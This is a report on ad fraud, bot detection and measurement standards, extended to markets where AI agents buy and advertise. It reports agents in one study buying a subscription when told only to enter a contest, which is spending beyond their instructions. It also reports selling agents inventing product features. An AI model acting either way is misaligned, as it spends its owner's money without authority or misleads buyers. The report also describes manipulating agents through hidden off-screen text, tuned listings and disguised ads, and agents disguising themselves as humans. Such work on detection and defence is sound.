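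Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* and randomly changed each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels. All the models they tested preferred products in the top row, but different models preferred different columns. An endorsement from the shop made agents more likely to choose a product, and a "sponsored" label made them less likely to. Agents also preferred lower prices and better ratings, as people do, but the strength of these preferences varied widely between models.

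They also had another agent make small changes to a product's description to suit the buying agents. In some cases this substantially increased the product's market share, although the product hadn't changed.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market in which assistants shopped for customers and businesses' agents sent them offers. Every model tended to accept the first offer it received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

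Newer models have replaced the ones in these experiments, so the effects may now be weaker or different. But the experiments show that a seller can gain customers without improving its service. They also make fake ratings more worrying, because sellers have a reason to buy ratings if agents prefer highly rated products. How agents respond to ERC-8004 scores is still unknown.

### Listings tuned to an agent's habits

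Once sellers know what a buying agent prefers, they can work on those features instead of improving the service, as operators of made-for-advertising sites did with ad metrics. A seller of freight-price data could pay for faster servers and better wording while its prices stayed out of date.

Neither practice is necessarily fraud. A clear, accurate description helps an agent find what it needs, just as a visible ad is better than a hidden one. The problem starts when the seller gains more from improving the description than from improving the product. Yang's experiments suggest that selling agents under competitive pressure will often invent features.

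Tuned listings could spread faster than tuned websites did. Thousands of buying agents may run the same model, so wording that works on one will probably work on many. A seller can also test hundreds of versions of a listing against the model before publishing any. But an update to the model can suddenly remove the advantage.

Buyers have some easy defences. A company can shuffle the listings before its agent sees them, so that position no longer helps any particular seller. It can also make the agent wait a second or two and then compare all the offers received, so that being first gives no advantage. The effect of wording is harder to remove, because the agent needs the description to identify what is for sale. If the agent can test a service, such as coding, it can buy a small sample from several sellers and choose by the results.

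If tuning affects agent markets the way it affected ad metrics, sellers that gain customers after rewriting their listings should deliver no better results than before. A marketplace could test this by randomly assigning each buyer to see the old or new description, then having an independent reviewer grade the purchases. If buyers who saw the new descriptions got services that suited them better, the rewriting added useful information, and the comparison with made-for-advertising sites would be wrong.

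## Telling unwanted machine traffic from the rest

Fake clicks, payments and ratings mostly come from software, so one defence is to detect activity by software and leave it out of the count. Ad networks have long done this with filters that look for signs that no person is present. Those signs stop being useful in a market where the honest customers are also software.

### Lists and limits

The simplest filters compare each visit with a list. Some bots, such as HTTP Archive's crawler, identify themselves, so an ad network can remove them by name. Other bots don't, but the network can list the internet addresses they use. A visit from a commercial data centre probably comes from a server, since a person at home normally has an address from a home internet provider. Ad networks also set limits. *Fighting Online Click-Fraud Using Bluff Ads* (Haddadi, 2010) describes flagging an address that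 sends many clicks from one web page in a short time.

The Media Rating Council uses the term "general invalid traffic" for traffic that these routine checks can catch, and "sophisticated invalid traffic" for disguised traffic that takes deeper analysis to find.

Lists and limits catch crawlers and simple scripts, but fraudsters can change their addresses. Methbot's operators registered their data-centre addresses in the names of home internet providers. Other fraudsters avoided data centres. Malwarebytes' *Clickjacking campaign abuses Google Adsense, avoids ad fraud bots* describes Bedep, malware that imitates a user in a hidden desktop on an infected computer and can produce millions of fake ad views a day.

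Limits on clicks failed for a similar reason. For *Measuring and Fingerprinting Click-Spam in Ad Networks* (2012), Dave, Guha and Zhang installed malware from the TDL-4 botnet on a test computer and watched it. The malware clicked one ad and then stopped for 24 hours, unless the computer received a new internet address. A large botnet can earn a lot this way without any address coming near a click limit. Limits on publishers did little better because, according to *Clicktok* (2019), attackers quickly abandoned publisher accounts once an ad network had marked them down.

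### Checks on the browser and on behaviour

A website can also examine the visitor's browser, which reveals its version, screen size, fonts, time zone and many other details. Together these are called a fingerprint. Missing or contradictory details expose a crude script. Fraudsters responded by using real browsers. Pearce and colleagues explain that the ZeroAccess program that clicked in a hidden window ran one, so it handled each page's code as a person's browser would.

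Behavioural checks look at what the visitor does. On one mobile ad network in the 2012 study, more than 95% of visitors left the researchers' page within a second, yet the network charged for over a third of the clicks. A check on time spent would have caught most of this traffic. Fraudsters then imitated people's behaviour or timed fraudulent clicks to follow it. TDL-4 waited until the computer's owner clicked on a search result before clicking an ad in the background.

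Behavioural checks are weakest when the visitor is a real person. Dave and colleagues found unused web addresses that resembled well-known ones, including a misspelling of an Indian bank's. When people in some countries mistyped the bank's address, the page automatically sent them through an ad to the real bank. The bank paid for the click, and the visitor behaved like an interested customer because they had been trying to reach the bank.

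### Decoy ads

Haddadi proposed a different check, in which an ad network occasionally shows a decoy ad that has nothing to do with the person seeing it and flags anyone who clicks decoys unusually often. In a small test with ordinary users, a real ad got 2 clicks in 264 views and a decoy got none in 140. This difference proves little, because at the real ad's click rate, 140 views would produce only about one click. Decoys also take up ad space, and too many would make the network look bad at choosing ads.

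Dave and colleagues tested decoys on a much larger scale. They ran 216 ads on ten ad networks and gave each real ad a twin made of five random English words. The nonsense ads attracted about 30,000 clicks and cost the researchers about $1,000. The researchers investigated clicks one by one and confirmed that at least 26% of those on well-known networks were fraudulent, while the networks had typically discounted only 6–20%. On one mobile network, the nonsense ad drew clicks as often as the real one, and the network charged for most of them.

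*ViceROI*, a later paper by the same three researchers (Dave, Guha and Zhang, 2013), describes a decoy form that asked visitors for their "mobile pen number" and "eyelid email". It received 734 submissions in 26 days. Of these, 422 came through two publishers that used the ZeroAccess malware, which submitted the form blank after a random wait of 60 to 160 seconds. Fake sign-ups like these help fraudsters get around smart pricing.

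No major ad network had adopted decoy ads by then, so fraudsters had no reason to avoid them. The researchers expected decoy forms to stop working once fraudsters learned about them. A language model could now easily recognise a nonsense ad.

Decoys can also catch malware that replays real clicks to look human. *Clicktok* proposes that the ad network plant its own clicks on a user's device, where the malware replays them along with the real ones. In tests, this caught about 95% of fake clicks, with at most 30 false alarms per million clicks.

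### Groups of accounts

Each of these checks examines one visit or one visitor at a time. A fraudster can spread clicks over many websites so that no single site stands out, but the sites may still share an owner. In the 2012 study, Dave and colleagues scored pairs of sites by how much they had in common, such as their hosting company, registration details and internet addresses. They then grouped similar sites and added up each group's clicks.

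One group of 21 sites accounted for 18% of the clicks on the nonsense search ads. The sites looked like busy question-and-answer forums, but the questions never changed and new posts disappeared after a few days. The owner bought cheap ads on one network to attract visitors, then showed them more expensive ads from another. The visitors were real, and neither network's rules forbade the practice. An owner can make such sites harder to group by hosting and registering them separately, but that costs money.

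ViceROI, the detector that the researchers described in 2013, instead calculates how much ad revenue each visitor produces for a publisher, then compares the distribution of those amounts with that of about ten trusted publishers. It flags publishers that earn far more per visitor than the trusted ones do. The researchers reasoned that fraudsters pay for each infected computer and risk punishment, so they need to earn more from each visitor than an honest site does. Fraudsters can escape detection by earning less, but that makes the fraud hardly worth the risk.

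The researchers tested ViceROI on three weeks of records from a large ad network. It caught 23.6% of the known click-spam (clicks from visitors with no interest in the ad) while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest. This catch rate is low, but the network uses many filters together, and only one of its nearly one hundred existing filters performed better. That filter recognised a single attack from one range of addresses, whereas ViceROI caught at least six kinds of scheme.

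### Why fraudsters have the advantage

Defenders rarely find out whether a particular click was genuine. An ad network sees a visitor's clicks on many advertisers' ads but very little of what the visitor does afterwards. The advertiser sees only what happens on its own site. They could combine their records, but an advertiser might falsely report fraud to get a discount, and the network could face privacy claims for sharing users' histories.

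Dave and colleagues showed in 2012 that an advertiser can still estimate the overall rate of click-spam. They placed an extra page between some ads and the advertiser's site, such as one that asked visitors to click a link to continue, which people interested in the ad are more likely to do. They also counted visitors as engaged, and therefore genuine, if they stayed for five seconds and moved the mouse.

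Suppose 200 visitors get past the extra page, and a nonsense ad shown equally often gets 40 visitors past it, so about 160 of the 200 are genuine. If 20 of them are engaged, one genuine visitor in eight is engaged. Another 1,000 visitors come straight to the site, and 50 of those are engaged. At the same ratio, about 400 of the 1,000 are genuine and the other 60% are click-spam.

This method assumes that the extra page doesn't change how likely a genuine visitor is to become engaged. On Google's and Bing's search ads, the estimates for two of the three keywords roughly matched the networks' own figures. But the estimates settled only after about 25 engaged visitors of each kind, which can take a small advertiser a long time to get. They also don't show which clicks were bad.

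Fraudsters get much better feedback than defenders do. A publisher that fakes clicks can tell from its payments whether the clicks passed the filter, then change its method and try again. The operators of 3ve also checked whether security companies had flagged their machines. Defenders often react only after an advertiser complains. The 2013 paper cites one scheme that took at least $14 million over four years before anyone stopped it.

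Ad networks therefore keep their filters secret, which slows fraudsters down but also prevents advertisers from judging whether the filters work. ViceROI is designed to avoid this trade-off by using a signal that fraudsters can't change without losing money, even if they know about it. Most of the signals in the next set of studies are easier to change.

### Recognising AI agents that use a browser

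Some AI agents operate a web browser for a person, so they have an honest purpose but show the technical signs of a bot. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven such agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a test website. The agents included ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet.

The researchers trained a classifier to tell the agents from people and from one another. They measured it by F1, which combines how often a label is right with the share of visitors of that kind the classifier finds, and has a maximum of 1. The classifier scored 0.82 with browser fingerprints alone and 0.999 with typing, scrolling and mouse movements. People moved the pointer across the page, whereas every agent's pointer jumped straight to where it clicked. Three agents also pasted text instead of typing it.

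Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, got similar results with six agents, 30 people and three conventional crawlers. Their seven-page test site included a button that appeared only when the pointer was over the right panel. A classifier using behaviour identified the agents and people with 100% accuracy. Accuracy was 86% using the timing of requests, 82% using the technical details sent with each request, and 77% using the way the browser set up an encrypted connection. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had almost the same technical details and connection set-up, so telling them apart required timing or behaviour, which both take a while to observe. After a visitor's first three requests, the classifier's F1 score was only a little over 0.6, even with all the signals combined.

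These results probably overstate how well the methods would work on the open web. Both classifiers had trained on other visits by the same agents, and neither study tested whether its classifier could recognise a new agent. When Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its behavioural score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80.

Adding browser fingerprints raised the score back to at least 0.93. But several of the agents ran on the same few computers throughout, so the classifier may partly have recognised the computers. The study by Kang and colleagues has a similar weakness, because participants used the researchers' laptop. When the researchers removed signals that could identify a particular machine, the score for recognising people by their encrypted connections fell from 0.97 to 0.84. The behavioural scores did not change.

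*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that try to pass as human, which neither of the earlier studies did. It used 1,025 recorded sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright, an automation tool. The researchers first trained four detectors to sort visitors into people and bots. Three classified 30–39% of the agent sessions as human, and the fourth classified them all as bots. When the researchers added a third category for agents, the new detectors identified every agent session. They still did after the researchers disguised the agent's mouse movements, even by replaying movements recorded from real people.

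The disguises failed because Playwright doesn't produce all the mouse and scroll-wheel signals that a physical mouse does. The detector identified the automation tool and didn't rely on the pauses for thought that the researchers had expected to reveal agents. It would probably miss an agent that controlled the computer in another way.

The comparison groups were also unusual. The people were solving CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep bots out, and probably moved the mouse more than someone reading a page. Choudhary and colleagues got the same result after removing typing and scrolling signals, but they kept the rate of mouse movement. The bots were simulated, so the study can't show whether the detector would distinguish an honest agent from a fraudulent bot using the same tool.

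Tools already on the market may be much less effective. Wang and colleagues turned on the free bot controls of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, and these fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, which identifies itself. Defenders can use the researchers' published code and data to add new agents to the classifier, but anyone can also use them to test a disguise against it.

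### How honest agents make flags unreliable

One signal that Choudhary and colleagues tried labelled every visitor an agent, so it found every agent, but only a third of its labels were right. A site that relies on a detector therefore needs to know what share of the detector's flags are correct, which depends on the mix of visitors.

Suppose a site gets 1,000,000 visits and 10% of them are fraudulent. If its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent visits (90,000) and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones (18,000), about 83% of the visits it flags are fraudulent.

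Now suppose AI agents make 40% of the honest visits, and the detector flags 60% of those. It wrongly flags 216,000 visits by agents and 10,800 by people. It still catches the same 90,000 fraudulent visits, but only about 28% of its flags are right. If the site blocks every flagged visit, it turns away about a quarter of its honest visitors.

| Honest visits made by agents | Honest visits wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
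|---|---|---|
| None | 18,000 | 83% |
| 5% | 44,100 | 67% |
| 40% | 226,800 | 28% |
| All | 540,000 | 14% |

The 60% is a cautious assumption, because the four detectors that sorted visitors into people and bots classified 61–100% of the agent sessions as bots. The 40% is hypothetical. Wang and colleagues cite Cloudflare's figure of 8.7% for AI bots' share of web-page traffic in 2025, but the last row of the table is the relevant one for a market in which agents buy from agents.

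The site could train its detector to recognise agents and let them through. If the detector then flagged only 2% of honest agents, false flags would fall back to 18,000. But fraudsters can use the same agent software. If half of the fraudulent visits came from such agents and the detector flagged only 2% of those, it would catch 46,000 fraudulent visits instead of 90,000. About 72% of the flags would be correct, but more than half of the fraudulent visits would get through.

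### Signals that still work when customers are software

A data-centre address, an automated browser and a pointer that jumps across the page are all normal for an honest agent, so they don't distinguish it from unwanted traffic. The 2012 method of estimating click-spam can also misclassify honest agents. An agent that followed the link on the extra page and bought something would not count as engaged if it never moved the mouse.

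Even technical contradictions are weaker evidence of fraud than they used to be, because agents that are not committing fraud also produce them. Kang and colleagues found that 93% of requests from one such agent, the open-source AutoGen, named different browsers in different places. They also found that 89% of requests from another, Browser Use, contained combinations of details that a normal browser would not produce.

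Akamai, which sells bot detection, accepts that sorting bots into good and bad, as its industry does, is no longer enough, and that honest agents may be classed as bad. It argues that detectors should look for intent. In its example, an agent that finds a product and buys it has good intent, while one that uses several accounts to buy up goods during a sale does not. But the detector would observe the use of several accounts and infer the intent from that. Signed credentials can help show who operates an agent, but the operator could still be faking demand.

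Decoys can still work if they test whether a purchase makes sense. Some websites catch bots with links that are hidden from people but present in the page's code, but many honest agents also read the code and could follow those links. A visible offer for a service with a nonsensical description is a fairer decoy, because an agent looking for freight prices has no reason to buy it. Agents do make foolish purchases, however, so a marketplace would first have to measure how often honest ones buy the decoy.

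Links between accounts remain useful, but honest agents can also share an owner, so a link only justifies checking the payments. Where an outside customer or advertiser pays, a marketplace could adapt ViceROI's comparison of revenue per visitor. The baseline would have to come from trusted sellers that serve agents, since one honest agent may make thousands of purchases a day. To catch operators who pay themselves, the marketplace would have to trace the money, as Ling and colleagues did.

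## Which non-human activity should count

Even if a filter recognised every piece of software, someone would still have to decide which activity is worth paying for. Ad networks found this difficult even when almost every honest visitor was a person.

### Why nobody could define an invalid click

In 2006 Alexander Tuzhilin, a professor of information systems, reviewed Google's click filters as part of a settlement with advertisers who had sued the company. Google defined invalid clicks as those made by prohibited means and "intended to artificially increase" a count. Tuzhilin points out in *The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report* that this definition depends on the clicker's intent, which a click log doesn't record.

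Some clicks are easy to classify. A click that leads to a purchase is almost certainly genuine, and a publisher that clicks the ads on its own site breaks Google's rules whatever its reasons. Repeat clicks are harder. If someone clicks an ad, leaves, and soon clicks it again to check a detail, the advertiser pays twice, and no software can determine whether the person remembered the ad well enough not to need the second look.

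Double clicks raise a similar problem. Some people click everything twice because older versions of Windows required it. If the second click comes a quarter of a second after the first, the person has had no time to reconsider buying. Tuzhilin therefore considered it invalid, though not fraudulent, because nobody meant any harm. If it comes ten seconds later, the person may have gone back to compare products. A filter needs a cut-off between the two, and he was uneasy that a click's validity could depend on whether that cut-off was 0.5 seconds or 1.1. Google once charged advertisers for double clicks and later stopped.

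In practice, Google therefore defined an invalid click as one that its filters flagged. Some filters looked for unusual activity, such as one person clicking an ad 100 times a week when people normally click it four times. Others applied fixed rules, such as the one for double clicks. Google made little use of models trained on past clicks, which need many examples already known to be good or bad.

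Tuzhilin concluded that Google's efforts were reasonable, but that paying per click had a "Fundamental Problem". No filter can always correctly apply a definition based on intent. Google also had to keep its filters' actual rules secret, so advertisers couldn't check why it had charged them for a click.

AI agents make it harder to decide which clicks should count. Searching for unusual activity works only if abnormal clicks are too rare to distort the baseline for normal ones, and agents could soon make up much of the honest traffic. The current definition in Google's *Invalid clicks* also still refers to intent, covering clicks that "don't represent a genuine interest in your business", and its examples include clicks from automated tools. A shopping agent is an automated tool, but its click may represent the genuine interest of the person who sent it.

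### The Media Rating Council's categories

The Media Rating Council issued its first rules on invalid traffic in October 2015 and revised them in June 2020. They avoid most questions about intent by listing kinds of activity that a measurement firm can look for. The 2020 version from the Media Rating Council has two lists, which include the following:

| | General invalid traffic | Sophisticated invalid traffic |
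|---|---|---|
| Software | Declared crawlers, known bad data-centre addresses, unknown browsers | Bots posing as people, browser automation, infected devices |
| Ads | Pages loaded in advance that nobody opens, ads one pixel wide | Hidden or stacked ads, sites posing as other sites |
| Behaviour | Implausibly fast or frequent activity | Click farms, tricks that cause accidental clicks, false claims of credit for a sale |
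| Must accredited firms detect it? | Yes | Only for some products, such as audience figures |
| Treatment | Firms remove it from billable counts | Firms that detect it report it separately from the net total |

Firms have to tell buyers how much general invalid traffic they removed. They report sophisticated invalid traffic only as a total for each campaign, to protect their detection methods. Outside auditors can inspect the filters and the evidence behind them, which partly solves Tuzhilin's secrecy problem, though advertisers still can't check individual clicks.

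The rules still depend partly on intent. When people view ads for money, their views are invalid traffic if someone organises them to inflate a count, but valid if they belong to an openly disclosed reward programme, even though the two groups may behave identically. A firm should report the reward programme's views separately.

The 2020 rules also require firms to report a "decision rate", the share of impressions for which they had enough information to judge validity. Suppose a firm can judge 800,000 of a campaign's 1,000,000 impressions and finds 8,000 of those invalid. Its decision rate is 80%, its invalid rate is 1%, and it has to report the other 200,000 impressions as unknown.

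Privacy protections complicate this, because they can hide details that a fraudster would also want to hide, such as the IP address. Ivie, Oliveri and Pinelli (2024), in *2024 IVT Interim Updates*, therefore told firms to analyse their decision rates by source and reason, and to separate traffic that is unknown because of privacy limits. Missing information alone doesn't show whether an impression is valid.

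### When a customer's agent loads an ad

Suppose a runner asks an AI agent to find shoes for a half marathon. The agent opens a magazine's review page, which loads an ad for a shoe brand. The agent recommends that brand, and the runner buys a pair. It is unclear whether the brand should pay for the ad.

Under current practice, activity by AI agents normally wouldn't count. *Seeing Beyond the Headlines* (Azad and Waters, 2026) explains that the verification firm HUMAN flags agents that declare themselves, including those of every major provider, as general invalid traffic. It flags undeclared or deceptive automation as sophisticated invalid traffic. HUMAN filters out tens of millions of AI-associated bid requests a week, far fewer than the 659 million a day that the Trapdoor apps sent at their peak. Azad and Waters say that agents are not yet a main source of abuse.

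HUMAN's distinction depends on whether software identifies itself, not on who sent it, so the runner's agent gets the same label as a crawler that copies pages to train a model. The Council's rules exempt legitimate browsing through a virtual machine in a data centre, and an agent's provider might argue that the runner is doing that. But the rules also list browser automation software as sophisticated invalid traffic, so the argument would probably fail.

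AdExchanger's *Advertising's Next Audience Isn't Human*, a column by Mark Zagorski of the verification firm DoubleVerify, argues that advertisers should value visits from agents acting for real consumers. Zagorski says these agents have a strong intention to buy and that "invalid traffic" is the wrong name for them. He accepts that most bot traffic is still worthless to advertisers. He wants agents to identify themselves, independent firms to verify them, and the industry to measure them separately. DoubleVerify could sell that verification. Zagorski also cites Cloudflare's finding that bots and agents together now produce more website traffic than people do, but that total doesn't show how many of them act for a consumer.

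Barrett Media's *If AI Is Part of the Audience, How Should It Be Counted?* states the opposing principle that an ad doesn't count if no human saw it. An advertiser that paid for a person's attention didn't get it from an agent's visit, however useful that visit was to the person who sent the agent.

These positions conflict only if publishers sell human and agent visits as the same product. Suppose a page loads an ad 900 times for people and 100 times for customers' agents, at $10 per thousand loads. An advertiser billed for all 1,000 pays $10 for 900 human views, or about $11.11 per thousand human views. The publisher could instead charge $9 for the human views and sell the 100 agent visits separately, at whatever price advertisers think they are worth.

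Publishers often can't separate the two yet. Digiday's *When bots look like buyers* reports that this has made some ad buyers nervous and that a few are already withdrawing their spending. Agents also often read a page without producing an ad impression, so the publisher earns nothing from the visit.

### The Council's grey area

The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (8 July 2026) lists "agentic validity" among the grey areas of invalid traffic. The term refers to distinguishing an agent's exposure to an ad when a human is involved. The guidance does not propose a rule. A rule would have to specify whether it is enough for a person to watch the agent browse, to read only its answer, or to have set it up months earlier to reorder shoes.

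In July the Council expected to complete its AI standards in phases during 2026 and early 2027. *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Council posted a later timetable on 10 November without explaining the change. The Council now plans to publish a first draft for comment in the first quarter of 2027 and a second phase by the middle of the year. The drafts will cover validity and ads inside chatbots. Measurement firms will probably keep excluding agents' visits until then, because the existing rules still apply.

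### Whether agents notice ads

The price of an agent's visit should depend on whether ads affect agents. *Machine-Readable Ads* (Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl, 2025) tested this on a copy of an Austrian news site. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash each did ten tasks, ten times each, using software that reads a page's code. Some tasks involved taking out a subscription, which several ads on the site offered.

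The agents never clicked the ordinary banners at the sides of the page. They used a strip at the bottom labelled "Order Now" or the "Subscribe" link at the top. The researchers then removed the strip and changed the banners. The table gives the number of runs, out of ten, in which each agent clicked a banner:

| Change to the side banners | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
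| "Order Now" as part of the image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A working button on top of the image | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Text in the page's code, positioned off screen | 9 | 10 | 10 |

OpenAI's Operator, which looks at the page as an image, ignored the banners with or without the button. The other agents rarely scrolled far. When the researchers put a discount code ten screens down, no agent found it in 30 runs.

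These results make viewability, the standard test of whether a person could have seen an ad, almost useless for agents. Nearly every click went to text that no person could see, and a banner in full view had no effect. The Council lists hidden ads as sophisticated invalid traffic, so a measurement firm could treat an ad format that works well on agents as fraud. However, the experiment used one site and older models, and a click during a task to subscribe doesn't show that an ad changed anyone's choice.

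In another task, the researchers told the agents to enter any contest they found and gave them fictitious card details to use if needed. The only contest came with a paid subscription, advertised at 20% off with a chance to win a trip. GPT-4o and Claude bought the subscription in all ten runs, and Gemini did in seven. In two other tasks, the agents could have subscribed to read sports articles behind a paywall, but none did. An advertiser would record the contest purchases as sales, although the user had asked only to enter a contest.

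Newer studies suggest that disguised advertising influences agents more than plain advertising does. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) tested four open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on products, jobs and rental listings. A bare advertising claim had little or no effect, but text that resembled user content steered all four. Sellers who get the same results will have a reason to disguise their ads.

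A listing's position can also matter more than its content. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), when agents chose between tools with identical directory listings, the first tool's share was about 72 percentage points higher, although Claude preferred the second. Adding a warning about sales language to the agents' instructions changed the choices of only one model in five. The paper recommends that directories keep sellers' sales text away from the agent.

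### Selling ads to agents

Some companies are already selling this kind of advertising. Digiday's *Ads for AI agents have a measurement problem*, published in August 2026, describes three approaches:

- OpenAds inserts an ad with a unique discount code when a chatbot reads a publisher's page. If the chatbot passes the code on and the user clicks the link, the advertiser can trace the visit back to the chatbot.
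- Oasy adds a sponsored text to a page when it detects an AI crawler. It hopes to charge for something close to a click or a referral.
- *Time* magazine puts sponsored questions and answers on plain-text pages for agents and counts the bots that visit. Its partner Mobian then puts the same questions to AI search engines and tracks how they describe the brand.

None of these methods shows whether the ad caused a sale. A visit shows that an agent fetched the page, but not that it used the ad. Mobian's questions show what a chatbot answers when Mobian asks, which may differ from what customers see. A discount code comes closest to a sale, but the runner might have bought those shoes anyway. OpenAds would then get credit for a customer it didn't bring in, as Uber's ad networks did. Digiday found that ad buyers were sceptical and that there was no accepted standard.

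Tracking links can also miss an agent's influence. *AI-shaped sales often get credited to search and direct, IAB warns* (Rijo, 2026) reports data cited by the trade body IAB, in which only 8.8% of visits after an AI system mentioned a brand came directly from that system. Most of the other visitors may have searched for the brand or typed in its address. But some of them would have visited without the mention, so the remaining 91.2% of visits can't all be credited to AI.

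The market for ads aimed at agents is still small. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef and Montazer, 2026) examined services that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools. Only 0.57% of 101,363 open addresses returned ads. The study counted 173 ad networks aimed at agents but only 226 servers that returned ads. About half of those servers' operators inserted the ads themselves. Just 9.3% of the ads had an explicit sponsored label, and most of the links hid their destinations.

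Ad labels matter more when an agent reads the ad than on a web page, because the person who pays may see only the agent's recommendation. Caroline Giegerich, who leads the IAB's AI work, says in Digiday's *The IAB is developing a framework to tackle AI advertising measurement* that some people see advertising to agents as an interesting test and others see it as deception. Pouryousef and Montazer propose a standard marker on each ad, which would let an agent give the ad less weight or tell its user about it.

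The history of impressions suggests that if publishers earn money for each visit by an agent, those visits will increase faster than the recommendations they lead to. Marketing Brew's *Some companies are using ads to influence AI agents* reports that *Time* keeps a list of agents it allows onto its site. Such a list could exclude crude fakes but not pointless visits by approved agents. An advertiser could test the ads by placing them on a random half of a publisher's agent pages, then asking chatbots the same shopping questions about both halves. If the ads don't make recommendations more likely, the visits are not worth buying.

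### Authority and purpose in agent markets

When agents buy services for themselves or their owners, whether a person made a purchase no longer determines whether it should count. Some people made x402 payments only to collect the PING token, while a company's agent may buy freight price data because the company needs it. A measure of demand should therefore count a purchase only if the owner of the money allowed it and the buyer wanted the service itself, rather than a higher count or a reward.

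| Event | Authority | Purpose | Count as demand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's agent buys freight prices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent buys a subscription to enter a contest | Doubtful | Doubtful | Only if the owner confirms it |
| A person pays a service to collect a free token | Yes | No | No |
| An operator pays itself to raise its ranking | Yes | No | No |
| Malware spends a victim's money to raise a seller's count | No | No | No |

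Authority is easier to check because an owner can record it in advance. A company could give its agent signed permission to spend up to $20 a month on freight data, and a marketplace could compare each purchase with that permission. But this check would not catch operators who pay themselves, because they have also authorised every payment.

A marketplace can't observe purpose directly, which was Tuzhilin's problem, so it would again need signs it can observe. One is whether the money leaves the payer's control, as in the study by Ling and colleagues. Another is whether a repeated event could make a difference, which is how Tuzhilin reasoned about double clicks. Suppose an agent pays for a freight price, receives no reply and pays again a quarter of a second later. If the seller updates its prices once a day, the second payment buys nothing new and the marketplace should count one purchase.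 For live currency prices, both payments might be useful. The cut-off for counting a repeat therefore has to depend on how often the service changes rather than how quickly a person can reconsider.

An operator who knew this rule could vary each request slightly to make it look new. A rule about where the money goes is safer to publish, because the operator must either give up the money or hide the link between its wallets.

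The marketplace won't be able to judge some payments, and it could report those as unknown, as the Council requires for impressions. If it can judge 600 of a seller's 1,000 payments and finds 540 of them genuine, it should publish a decision rate of 60% and a valid rate of 90%. The other 400 should not count towards the seller's ranking until there is evidence that they were real purchases.

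## Proving who is selling and who is buying

A marketplace may be able to find out who made a purchase even if it can't tell why. Advertisers have been working on a similar problem since 2017, because many were paying for ad space on well-known websites that those websites had never offered.

### Selling ad space under another site's name

In domain spoofing, a cheap site sells its ad space under a respected site's name. Suppose advertisers pay $10 per thousand impressions on a newspaper's site, the Daily News, and $1 on a gossip site. The gossip site's owner sends an exchange a bid request that names the Daily News. The winning advertiser pays the newspaper's price, and its ad appears on the gossip site or nowhere. Methbot made its money this way. Another botnet, HyphBot, sent 1.5 billion spoofed requests a day before the ad company Adform exposed it in November 2017.

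Bashir, Arshad and colleagues (2019), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard*, explain that spoofing worked because buyers couldn't tell which companies a publisher had authorised to sell its space. IAB Tech Lab's remedy has three parts:

1. The publisher puts a text file called ads.txt on its website. Each line names an exchange and an account number there. It also states whether the publisher controls the account ("DIRECT") or has hired another company to manage it ("RESELLER").
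2. The exchange publishes a file called sellers.json, which lists every account it pays, who owns the account, and whether the owner is a publisher or an intermediary.
3. Each bid request carries a list of all the companies that have handled the ad space, in order.

A buyer starts with the exchange offering the ad space and looks up the account that will receive the money. If the account belongs to a reseller, the buyer looks up the reseller's supplier, and so on back to the publisher. The buyer then checks that the publisher's ads.txt file authorises these sellers.

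Suppose the Daily News has one line in its file, which authorises account 101 at an exchange called BigExchange. The gossip site has account 202 at the same exchange.

| | Honest bid | Spoofed bid |
|---|---|---|
| Site named in the bid | Daily News | Daily News |
| Account that receives the money | 101 | 202 |
| Owner of that account in sellers.json | Daily News | Gossip site |
| Does the Daily News list the account in ads.txt? | Yes | No |
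| Result | Passes | Fails |

The gossip site could use account 101 in its bid and pass the check, but BigExchange would then pay the Daily News. To profit, the gossip site needs a deal with whoever controls an account that the Daily News has authorised.

### Adoption and errors

Bashir and colleagues collected ads.txt files from the 100,000 most popular websites between January 2018 and April 2019. Among sites that sold ads by auction, the share with a file rose from 46.6% to 62.3%. Google gave publishers a strong reason to adopt the files by making authorised ad space the default for buyers on its exchange. Among sites with a file, the share whose observed sales all went through authorised sellers rose from 46% in April 2018 to 77% a year later.

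This was a quick improvement for a voluntary standard, but the researchers couldn't measure how much fraud the standard prevented. Pixalate, which sells fraud detection, claimed a 10% reduction. Large exchanges also kept selling space from sites without a file, which buyers couldn't check. About 41% of the sites selling through Google's exchange had no file.

Of the 2,381 different seller names in the ads.txt files, 1,346 did not match a working web domain, often because of a typing error such as "rubicnproject.com" for "rubiconproject.com". Digiday reported that a misspelling can make a buyer reject an honest publisher. Some resellers also asked publishers they had no business relationship with to list them, and a publisher that agreed made its own file less useful. Digiday adds that ads.txt doesn't stop an authorised middleman from selling an ordinary display slot as a more expensive video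 slot.

*Welcome to the Dark Side* (2023) points out that the system works only if every company respects it. Exchanges have to refuse space they aren't authorised to sell, and buyers have to refuse unauthorised sellers. Buyers also have to trust a publisher's authorised resellers, although *Establishing Trust in Online Advertising with Signed Transactions* (2020) notes that these resellers may have received the space from someone unauthorised.

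### Unrelated sites that share a seller account

A company that owns several newspapers can sell all their ad space through one account. The standards allow this but give buyers no reliable way to check that the sites sharing an account are related. In *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation*, Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq (2022) studied "dark pools", in which unrelated sites share an account and a disreputable site can pass as a reputable one.

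Suppose the Daily News lets the gossip site use account 101 in return for a share of the income. The gossip site lists account 101 in its ads.txt file, and BigExchange's records show the account exists. The basic checks succeed, so the buyer may assume BigExchange has vetted the gossip site. A stricter buyer could reject any site whose name differs from the account owner's, but that would also exclude the Daily News's own sports site.

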